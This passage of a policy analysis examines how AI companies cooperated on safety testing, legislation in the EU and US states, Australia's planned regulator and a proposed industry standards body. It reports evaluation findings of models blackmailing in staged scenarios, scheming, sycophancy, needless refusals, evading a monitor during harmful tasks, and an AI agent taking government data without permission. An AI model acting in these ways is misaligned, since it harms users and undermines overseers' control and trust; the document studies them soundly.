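Federal contracts are a more plausible motive. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all took part in a Pentagon pilot programme in 2025, so four of the five companies with CAISI agreements were also trying to sell AI to the military. Anthropic's case is a partial test of this motive. In early 2026 its talks with the Pentagon over a $200 million contract collapsed because the company would not allow some uses of its AI, such as surveillance of Americans. The Indian Express' *How talks between Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell apart* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a security risk and said it would be cut off from government work.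 OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same night.

Anthropic's agreement with CAISI apparently survived the quarrel, since NIST described the May 2026 agreements as building on the earlier partnerships. That counts against the idea that Anthropic allowed testing only in return for contracts. But Anthropic could have hoped to win the contracts back, and NIST did not say whether the renegotiation came before or after the quarrel.

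It is hard to tell whether companies cooperate out of goodwill or because of contracts. The commerce secretary made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. A company that withdrew would lose that contact and might have to explain itself to officials who could do it serious harm, as Anthropic had found.

OpenAI's statements are better direct evidence that companies valued the expertise. OpenAI (2025) singled out CAISI and the UK institute for the particular value they add by building and standardising evaluation tools. A year later, it asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company that accepted testing only to please officials would have little reason to want a stronger tester. Government can also offer tests that use classified knowledge, which few private evaluators could do.

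None of these motives had to be very strong for the companies to continue, because the agreements were non-binding, CAISI could not stop a release, and by 2026 it was keeping its results private. In terms of the earlier model, the tester gave the companies some private gain, r, at a low cost, c. Their continued cooperation therefore doesn't show that they would accept a tester with the power to delay a product.

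### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results together on 27 August. Neither company credited a government official with the idea. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) thank three OpenAI employees and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, for facilitating the exercise.

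Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran the same tests on its own models for comparison. They accessed each other's models through the paid APIs open to any developer, and each relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other. They shared their results with each other before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

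In Anthropic's largest test, an "auditor" based on Claude invented a situation, played the people in it and talked to the model under test, often for dozens of turns. A second copy of Claude scored the conversation, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. In one case the auditor posed as a partner in a wealth-management firm that wanted higher fees. GPT-4.1 recommended risky investments, including funds that borrow to magnify their returns, for a 68-year-old widow who had said she was worried about volatility. It calculated that her annual fees would rise from about 0.97% to as much as 3.2%.

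OpenAI relied more on fixed sets of questions and staged tasks. To test for scheming, meaning deliberate deception or sabotage, it used 13 scenarios designed with Apollo Research and ran each 100 times. In one, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that breaking the promise would produce a much better result.

The main results with usable comparisons were these.

| Test | Tester | Result |
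|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied more readily than Claude Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were about equally cautious. |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | 9% of attempts for o3, 1% for o4-mini |
| Protecting a secret password | OpenAI | Perfect scores for both Claude models and o3 |
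| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more things up. |
| Scheming | OpenAI | Lowest for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, with almost no difference between the two companies overall |

In its summary, Anthropic rated o3 and o4-mini as equal to or better than its own models on overall alignment, meaning how reliably a model avoids harmful or unwanted behaviour. In the detailed results, however, o4-mini did worse than Anthropic's best models on many measures, including misuse. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, and in a few conversations models encouraged what looked like delusions.

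Both companies published results that favoured the other. OpenAI's automatic grader rated the Claude models as somewhat easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI reported that its staff had read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grader errors. Anthropic reported that its own models were much better than OpenAI's at carrying out a harmful task without a monitor noticing, though it attributed most of the difference to general ability and to its test setup.

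### What the results can bear

Neither company presented the results as a ranking. Bowman and colleagues used software built for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of the conversations. The researchers could not read the OpenAI models' private reasoning, and they left out o3-pro because it didn't work with their tools. Their scores also depend on which of 250 starting prompts the auditor explored, so the absolute values mean little.

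OpenAI's scheming tests, by contrast, may have favored Claude, because OpenAI had developed most of the scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models. OpenAI also ran the factual questions without web access, although models score extremely well on them when they can search. Both companies stressed that the scenarios were artificial and extreme and did not show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

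The exercise was useful mainly as a check on each company's own methods. OpenAI learned that its reasoning models held up in tests it had not designed, and that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found. Anthropic got new evidence about its models, as well as ideas for improving its tools. Outside testing is useful even when it confirms what a company already believes, especially if the tester would benefit from proving the company wrong.

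Testing each other's models took staff time and caused the companies some embarrassment. But by the time they published the results, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested the newer Claude Opus 4.1, and each could say it had made progress on the problems. No launch depended on the results, and neither company had to show the other an unreleased model, which was the most sensitive part of what they were giving CAISI.

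Even so, the exercise is some of the best evidence that cooperation did not depend on government convening. It was new, it began during the federal withdrawal, and it let each company criticise the other's products in public. Unlike the joint work on distillation, it had no obvious commercial benefit, although both companies could expect some credit for openness.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how easily others could repeat the exercise. OpenAI found the tests "overall straightforward to run" and hoped the exercise would be a model for the industry. Anthropic found that it required "substantial logistical investment" and expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing. It thought publishing its test materials would reach more developers with less effort. Anthropic formed this view as a willing participant, before any later dispute, and the view already made a regular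 programme look unlikely.

### The second agreement

The companies considered another round of testing each other's models. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement before that year's series of security incidents involving OpenAI's technology. The companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract earlier in 2026, according to a Chinese news summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, for flaws and dangers, and promised not to keep the other's data.

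Accounts of what happened next conflict. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the companies as still negotiating. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that they had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but his source was a podcast's summary of the coverage. The Information wrote that the companies "neared" a deal in "the recent past", which fits a failed negotiation better than an ongoing one. Neither company appears to have announced a signed contract or a second exercise since.

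Ehsan suggests two obstacles. One is distillation, since a tester would collect many of a rival's outputs. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to address this. The other is legal liability, because if Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a dangerous flaw and OpenAI kept selling the model, people harmed by the model could use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar, said a company that ignored a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability.

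A company might refuse to sign for these reasons, but they don't show why these two didn't sign. The same risks existed in 2025, when the two companies went ahead. But a binding contract brings lawyers in earlier, and by 2026 the companies had more money at stake and were more worried about distillation.

Ehsan concludes that testing between rivals cannot stay voluntary, because the first company to accept it creates a legal record that the others avoid. The 2025 exercise shows that rivals can test each other voluntarily at least once. His argument is stronger for a permanent arrangement, where warnings would accumulate and a company that dropped out would attract attention. He also warns that two dominant companies could certify each other and make it harder for smaller ones to compete, without improving safety much.

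CAISI's findings could also become evidence in court, but it avoids some of these problems because it doesn't sell a competing model. This probably explains why developers would give it unreleased models with the safeguards removed, while OpenAI and Anthropic discussed giving each other only what any customer could buy. Independent private evaluators might do the same job, but companies worry about leaks from them too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes proposals to have employees watch evaluators embedded in the firms as they work. A rival's tests can still improve the next model, but under the terms OpenAI and Anthropic discussed, they would have come too late to affect the decision to release the current one.

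## European and state law as other sources of pressure

Other governments may have kept up the pressure on developers when the White House stepped back. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws between September 2025 and July 2026. These laws require several things companies had already promised to do. If these laws sustained the cooperation, companies should have continued mainly the practices the laws require.

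None of these duties applied in the first six months of the federal withdrawal, when the Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models. In making these agreements, the companies were at most responding to laws they expected.

### What signing the EU code involves

The EU's AI Act puts duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, and further duties on the few whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help companies comply. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the one on safety and security is only for developers of the most advanced models.

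Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. For signatories, the Commission will mainly check whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other means, such as a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with the code's. The European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that these companies may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. In the earlier model, signing lowers c, the cost of meeting a duty that the company has anyway, so a signature is weak evidence of goodwill.

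Signing also committed companies to little in the first year. They could withdraw at any time, and the Commission's AI Office said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, allowing it to request information, demand access to models and have models recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties took effect.

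### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies initially signed the EU's AI code of practice, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In early September 2026, five weeks after the enforcement powers began, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page listed 21 full signatories, still including those six, as well as Anthropic. Staying on the list is only modest evidence of commitment, because leaving would have invited more scrutiny.

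xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments is on the list.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code six months into the federal withdrawal, even though the US administration opposed it. Bertuzzi reported that the administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The signatures are good evidence that European law could influence American developers even against the White House's wishes.

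But signing the code did not ensure that a company had good safety practices. Mistral signed all three chapters but still had no safety framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute gave xAI an F that month. The Commission could not yet enforce the rules, and the institute was not grading compliance with the code, so neither result proves a breach.

Meta refused to sign the code but stayed in the Frontier Model Forum. These choices are consistent if Meta was willing to cooperate only where nobody could enforce anything, since the forum doesn't inspect its members, whereas the code gives a regulator a detailed list to check signatories against. But refusing was not simply the easiest course, because Meta was still subject to the AI Act and had made its compliance harder to demonstrate.

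Meta's record also makes it hard to attribute much to the code. Meta refused the code, but it had already published a safety framework before the code came out. *Wrapping up 2025* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) placed Meta in the lower of two groups of companies, but Meta had also done badly in 2024, before the code came out. Its refusal may reflect an existing attitude to regulation more than it explains the company's later conduct.

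### California's SB 53

California was the first American state to legally require the safety frameworks that developers had promised voluntarily. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but objected that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

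The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduce the risk, use outside assessors and protect unreleased model weights. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The companies had already promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, though not all of them did.

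The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The fine alone would hardly persuade them to hold back a profitable model, although a lawsuit by the state would also damage their reputation.

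SB 53 requires a developer to say how it identifies dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer choose the thresholds and decide whether to pause when a model reaches them. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. SB 53 allowed this as long as Anthropic published the change and its reasons. The law may discourage ambitious promises, since a company can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework but not for leaving it out.

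### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), most of the amendments brought it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require a warning within 24 hours of any imminent risk of death or serious injury.

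Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish frameworks and have an outside auditor check every year whether they comply. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents. After the audit, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

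Lawmakers had tried to require audits before. In February 2025, an Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), proposed a yearly audit. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version of SB 53 that would have required one starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require audits.

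The Illinois audit supplies the outside verification that King and Lenox found missing from Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. It should raise p, the chance that somebody notices a broken promise, but it mainly tests whether a company followed a framework it wrote itself. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could do everything its framework says and still release something risky. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That worry is reasonable for the first few audits, though the delay until 2028 leaves time to write some standards.

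OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which counts against the idea that they cooperated voluntarily only to prevent legislation. They may have wanted similar rules in every state, since they preferred a federal framework and feared a patchwork of state laws. An OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that Illinois, California and New York could together create a "de facto national direction of travel". Complying also requires little new work from a developer that already publishes a framework, while a competitor without one has to catch up.

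### The promises and the laws that followed

The table covers American laws. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, so California's incident rule was the first only within the United States.

| Practice | Earlier voluntary promise | First US law to require it | Duty begins | How common the practice was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
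| Publish a safety framework | Seoul commitments, 2024 | California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | In place before the law at 12 companies. At least five published before the bill's introduction on 7 January 2025, and most of the others while it was pending. |
| Publish a report with each new model | White House commitments, 2023 | California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | In place before the bill, but unevenly. The 16 White House signatories averaged 64% on public reporting at the end of 2024. |
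| Report incidents to government | White House promise to share information about risks, with no deadline | California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Fixed deadlines came only with the law. While the bill was pending, forum members agreed to share some information with one another. |
| Allow an outside audit of compliance | Rarely a firm promise, though G42 committed to yearly audits | Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | Regular audits by most large developers, if they come, will follow the law. |

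The Paris summit deadline explains the frameworks published in early 2025 better than a California bill introduced five weeks before the summit, so their publication while the bill was pending is weak evidence that it prompted them. State law more plausibly influenced the fuller versions that companies published later.

Lawmakers first required what the leading companies already did. They added audit requirements last, and these also take effect latest. Few companies had promised audits. Companies' voluntary frameworks and model reports helped shape the law at least as much as the law kept companies producing them.

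### The federal order against state AI laws

The administration also tried to reduce the pressure from the states. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order allowed for court challenges and the withholding of federal funds, according to the Future of Life Institute, which opposed it.

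An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress could override one, but in July 2025 the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. The White House was still urging Congress to pre-empt state AI laws in March 2026, the month New York finalised its law. Illinois acted four months later. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so companies had some reason to doubt that these duties would last.

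Anthropic and OpenAI backed another state law after the order. If only fear of state penalties had kept the companies' safety work going, the order should have encouraged them to do less, so their support is some evidence of a wider interest in common rules. But the order left California's law in force, and a company planning for the next year still had to comply with it.

The federal withdrawal may have produced some of this state pressure. Newsom justified SB 53 partly by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act. Federal inaction did not cause all of the legal pressure on developers, since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and SB 53's sponsor introduced the bill two weeks before Trump revoked the Biden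 order.

### Australia's response to a security breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information without permission from an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The company apologised for both the breach and its slow response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The delay may have been more serious than the breach, because the portal was open to the public and the information has since been published.

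California's reporting rule, part of SB 53, might not have helped. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if somebody is hurt or killed. It covers other harm only if the harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The rule also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Unless OpenAI's agent met that test, the breach probably fell outside the rule. A company can therefore obey the law without disclosing an incident that another government would want to know about.

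On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would make safety rules compulsory for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six planned duties:

- keep security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of models;
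- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government plans to legislate in 2027, but it published no draft law, start date or definition of which companies are covered, according to Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*. The parliamentary committee advising the government gave more detail in its final report, which recommended giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also recommended barring regulators from using some compulsory disclosures to impose penalties, which could make companies less afraid to report.

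OpenAI told the committee in October that it would support compulsory incident reporting in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The company had just apologised for late disclosure, so it could hardly have opposed the idea. Australia's plans can't explain cooperation in 2025, because the breach that prompted them happened in June 2026, but they show how a failure of voluntary disclosure can lead a government to legislate.

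### What was still voluntary after 2025

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required the large developers it covers to publish a safety framework. Continued publication after that date is therefore weak evidence of a developer's motives, even if it had published a framework since 2023. The same is true of basic reports on new models and reports of the most serious incidents, which the law also requires. The EU code is voluntary only in the sense that a company may refuse to sign it, since the company must obey the AI Act either way.

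Companies still chose their own risk thresholds and whether to promise a pause. No American statute required them to share jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, pay for outside safety research, let CAISI test their unreleased models, or test one another's models. Independent audits remain voluntary under Illinois law until 2028. Many of the state duties also don't apply to smaller companies, though European law may.

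Britain also still relied heavily on companies' consent. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, of independent verification of safety claims and of compulsory incident reporting. AI companies can therefore refuse British testers' requests for access.

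The largest developers weakened their promises to pause, but the forum's members kept exchanging warnings and companies kept giving CAISI access to their models. No statute required any of these practices, so the burden each placed on companies explains the difference better than law does. European and state law probably did more to keep companies publishing safety documents, and to make those documents fuller, than to keep the companies cooperating.

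## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to set safety standards for the most capable AI models. The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, and turned to a private one when that effort stalled. This shows how they responded when they asked for government involvement and didn't get it, but it all happened after federal interest had partly returned in June, so it can't show how they behaved during the withdrawal.

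### From a federal body to a private one

In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the federal government to do more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted "more serious and binding regulation of AI", including a way to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI asked for less; its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions the company's call for a durable American framework and a stronger CAISI, the federal testing unit.

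Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the standards body. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) dates his proposal to 14 July. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It would test the most powerful AI systems before release. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power.

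Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the three companies' positions. All of them wanted the United States to set the terms, and they wanted rules only for the few models that could cause a catastrophe. But they disagreed about who should have the final say. Amodei wanted a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the start to block a release. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body with federal oversight, though ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he would accept either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. The later turn to a private body was therefore a smaller concession for Google than for Anthropic.

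The White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays The Information's account that the draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI regulation. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. The president's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had already attacked the general idea in August, writing in a dispute with Amodei that any regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) reported that he predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and an advantage for China.

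The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, according to the same account. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the companies' discussions began before 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the collaboration had been going on for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

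Some of these events are much better supported than others. Hassabis published his proposal and OpenAI confirmed the talks, but the draft order and the White House message rest on unnamed people who spoke to one news organisation. Stan notes that her outlet had not verified the report. The accounts also don't give a date for the message. If officials sent it in July, the companies may have been following instructions when they began talking, but if they sent it in September, the talks had already started.

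### What the body would do

SAFA's main planned tasks were to set standards for outside tests before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, decide what qualifications auditors need, and turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The incident rules might define which events count as serious and what a company must disclose about them, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*.

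Turning promises into practices could matter most, because the promises were loose. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments agreed to have outside experts attack their models before release, but the commitments didn't specify how many experts, for how long, or whether they should see the finished version. A company could hire two people for an afternoon and claim to have kept the promise. If SAFA specified, say, four weeks of testing on the version that customers will receive, an auditor could check whether a company had complied.

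The planners wanted a body with more power than the Frontier Model Forum to implement its standards, and they were considering letting it test models itself. They may also have found the forum's membership inconvenient. Meta sits on the forum's board, and Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, arguing that each company should be responsible for its own products.

Whether SAFA should run tests was still undecided in September, partly because CAISI was already running some. Members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources to examine increasingly complex models, a reasonable doubt given its small budget. Some wanted SAFA to supplement CAISI's tests, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work. A private tester would also lack CAISI's access to classified knowledge.

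The planners had not decided who would belong either. They expected the first round of assessments not to cover Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download. Those developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks that SAFA itself would write.

The people being considered for senior posts had close ties to government. The companies reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He was a senior White House adviser on AI from January 2025 to June 2026, including the whole period when the administration was least interested in safety work. Others being considered included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Paul Christiano, a candidate for scientific adviser, advised CAISI and sat on the board of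 OpenAI's foundation, so he would have helped set standards for a company whose foundation he oversaw with other board members. The planners had not yet formally approached some candidates.

### What FINRA has and SAFA would lack

FINRA belongs to the industry it regulates, but it gets its power from Congress. Without similar power, the Standards Authority would resemble FINRA mostly in who pays for it and who writes the first draft of its rules.

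| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join. | Undecided |
| Rules | The SEC must approve most changes. | The industry would set standards without government oversight. |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | None announced |
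| Antitrust | Courts protect some conduct that the SEC supervises. | No exemption |

FINRA and SAFA differ most clearly in the effect of expulsion. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, so the threat alone gets most firms' attention. An AI developer that left SAFA or was expelled could keep selling the same model. In the model from the first section, audits and incident reports would raise p, the chance that somebody notices a breach. But s, the penalty, would still mainly be embarrassment and whatever a regulator or court could do under existing law.

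SAFA would still improve on the chemical industry's Responsible Care if it required outside auditors from the start, though its planners had not announced any penalties either. Voluntary tests are also easy to skip. Anthropic, one of the three companies, had just decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI institute before release, a first for a major model, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A company may have a decent reason for such a decision, but a standards body without compulsory powers can only ask what it is and has no way to require the test.

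Federal supervision also protects people outside the group that writes the rules. If the largest brokers wrote a rule that served mainly to drive out small ones, the SEC could refuse to approve it. Under the SAFA plan, a smaller AI company that objected to a similar rule would have to persuade its competitors or sue them.

### Why cooperation may break the law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, which could easily include an agreement to hold back products. Suppose two developers each have a new model ready in March. Either may decide on its own to wait until May. If they agree to wait together, customers can't get a better model from either of them and neither company loses sales to the other, so the agreement looks like collusion even if the developers made it out of caution.

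A good motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI companies could argue that they were responding to much greater dangers, but a court might not treat them differently.

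Much of SAFA's work would carry less risk. Competitors in many industries agree on test methods, and a company that uses a shared test still decides for itself when to release its product. The risk grows once the members promise not to release a model until it passes. That promise would do the most for safety, but it could delay several competing products at the same time.

Amodei wrote in his essay that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver" before companies could safely hold such discussions (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*). OpenAI was willing to go ahead without one. Lehane said that ensuring safety together outweighed the need for an exemption, and pointed out that aviation companies had worked together on safety for decades. The aviation comparison is a good argument for sharing test methods and accident reports, but a weaker one for agreeing to delay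 products. Aviation also has a federal regulator that can ground an aircraft without the agreement of its manufacturer's competitors.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or protecting a strong market position from challengers. His commission is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. His remarks gave the companies little reason to expect leniency, though he did not say that a standards body would be illegal.

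Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and set out to show how the companies could structure safety talks in the meantime. If they are right that useful talks can be lawful, companies that say they need an exemption may be asking for more freedom than safety requires. But plaintiffs had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. Even a company that expects to win such a case has to pay to defend itself and may have to hand over internal messages.

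Congress was considering a bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would create a limited antitrust exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, and legislators had reportedly included it in a defence bill. The exemption would suit the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had withheld some information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. As Kitson describes it, the bill wouldn't cover an agreement on when to release a model, so it would leave SAFA's hardest legal problem unsolved.

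FINRA has an answer to that problem because the SEC supervises it. In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commission rates because Congress had given the SEC power over them. Courts apply such protection narrowly, and a White House order alone would probably not have given it to an AI body. Still, a body that answered to a federal agency would have had a stronger antitrust defense than three competitors acting alone. By giving up federal oversight, the companies gave up that stronger defense as well as a source of credibility.

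### Cohere's objection

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post on 13 September he agreed that AI needs guardrails but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

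Rules can exclude competitors without mentioning them. If SAFA required an audit costing $5 million for each model, its founders could easily pay, but a company with $50 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it on each audit. If SAFA required developers to monitor how customers use a model and cut off anyone who misuses it, a company that sells access through its own servers could comply. The developer of an open model couldn't, because customers run it on their own machines. Both rules would have a real safety purpose, so it would be hard to tell from the text whether the founders had written them to protect the public or to protect themselves from competition.

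Other industries' standards bodies have had this problem. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld antitrust liability for a maker of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring. The company had helped pack a standards meeting with new members to vote to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code, though the steel makers also said they were worried about safety.

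Gomez has his own interests in this dispute. Cohere competes with all three companies, and it would have more work to do than most under a demanding standard, since Stelling and colleagues gave its safety framework the lowest score of the 12 they studied. That is a reason to discount his word "cartel", but his question about who writes the rules still needs an answer. SAFA's planners had a partial one, since SAFA would cover only the most capable models and so leave most small developers alone. They weakened that answer by proposing that SAFA also decide which models it covers.

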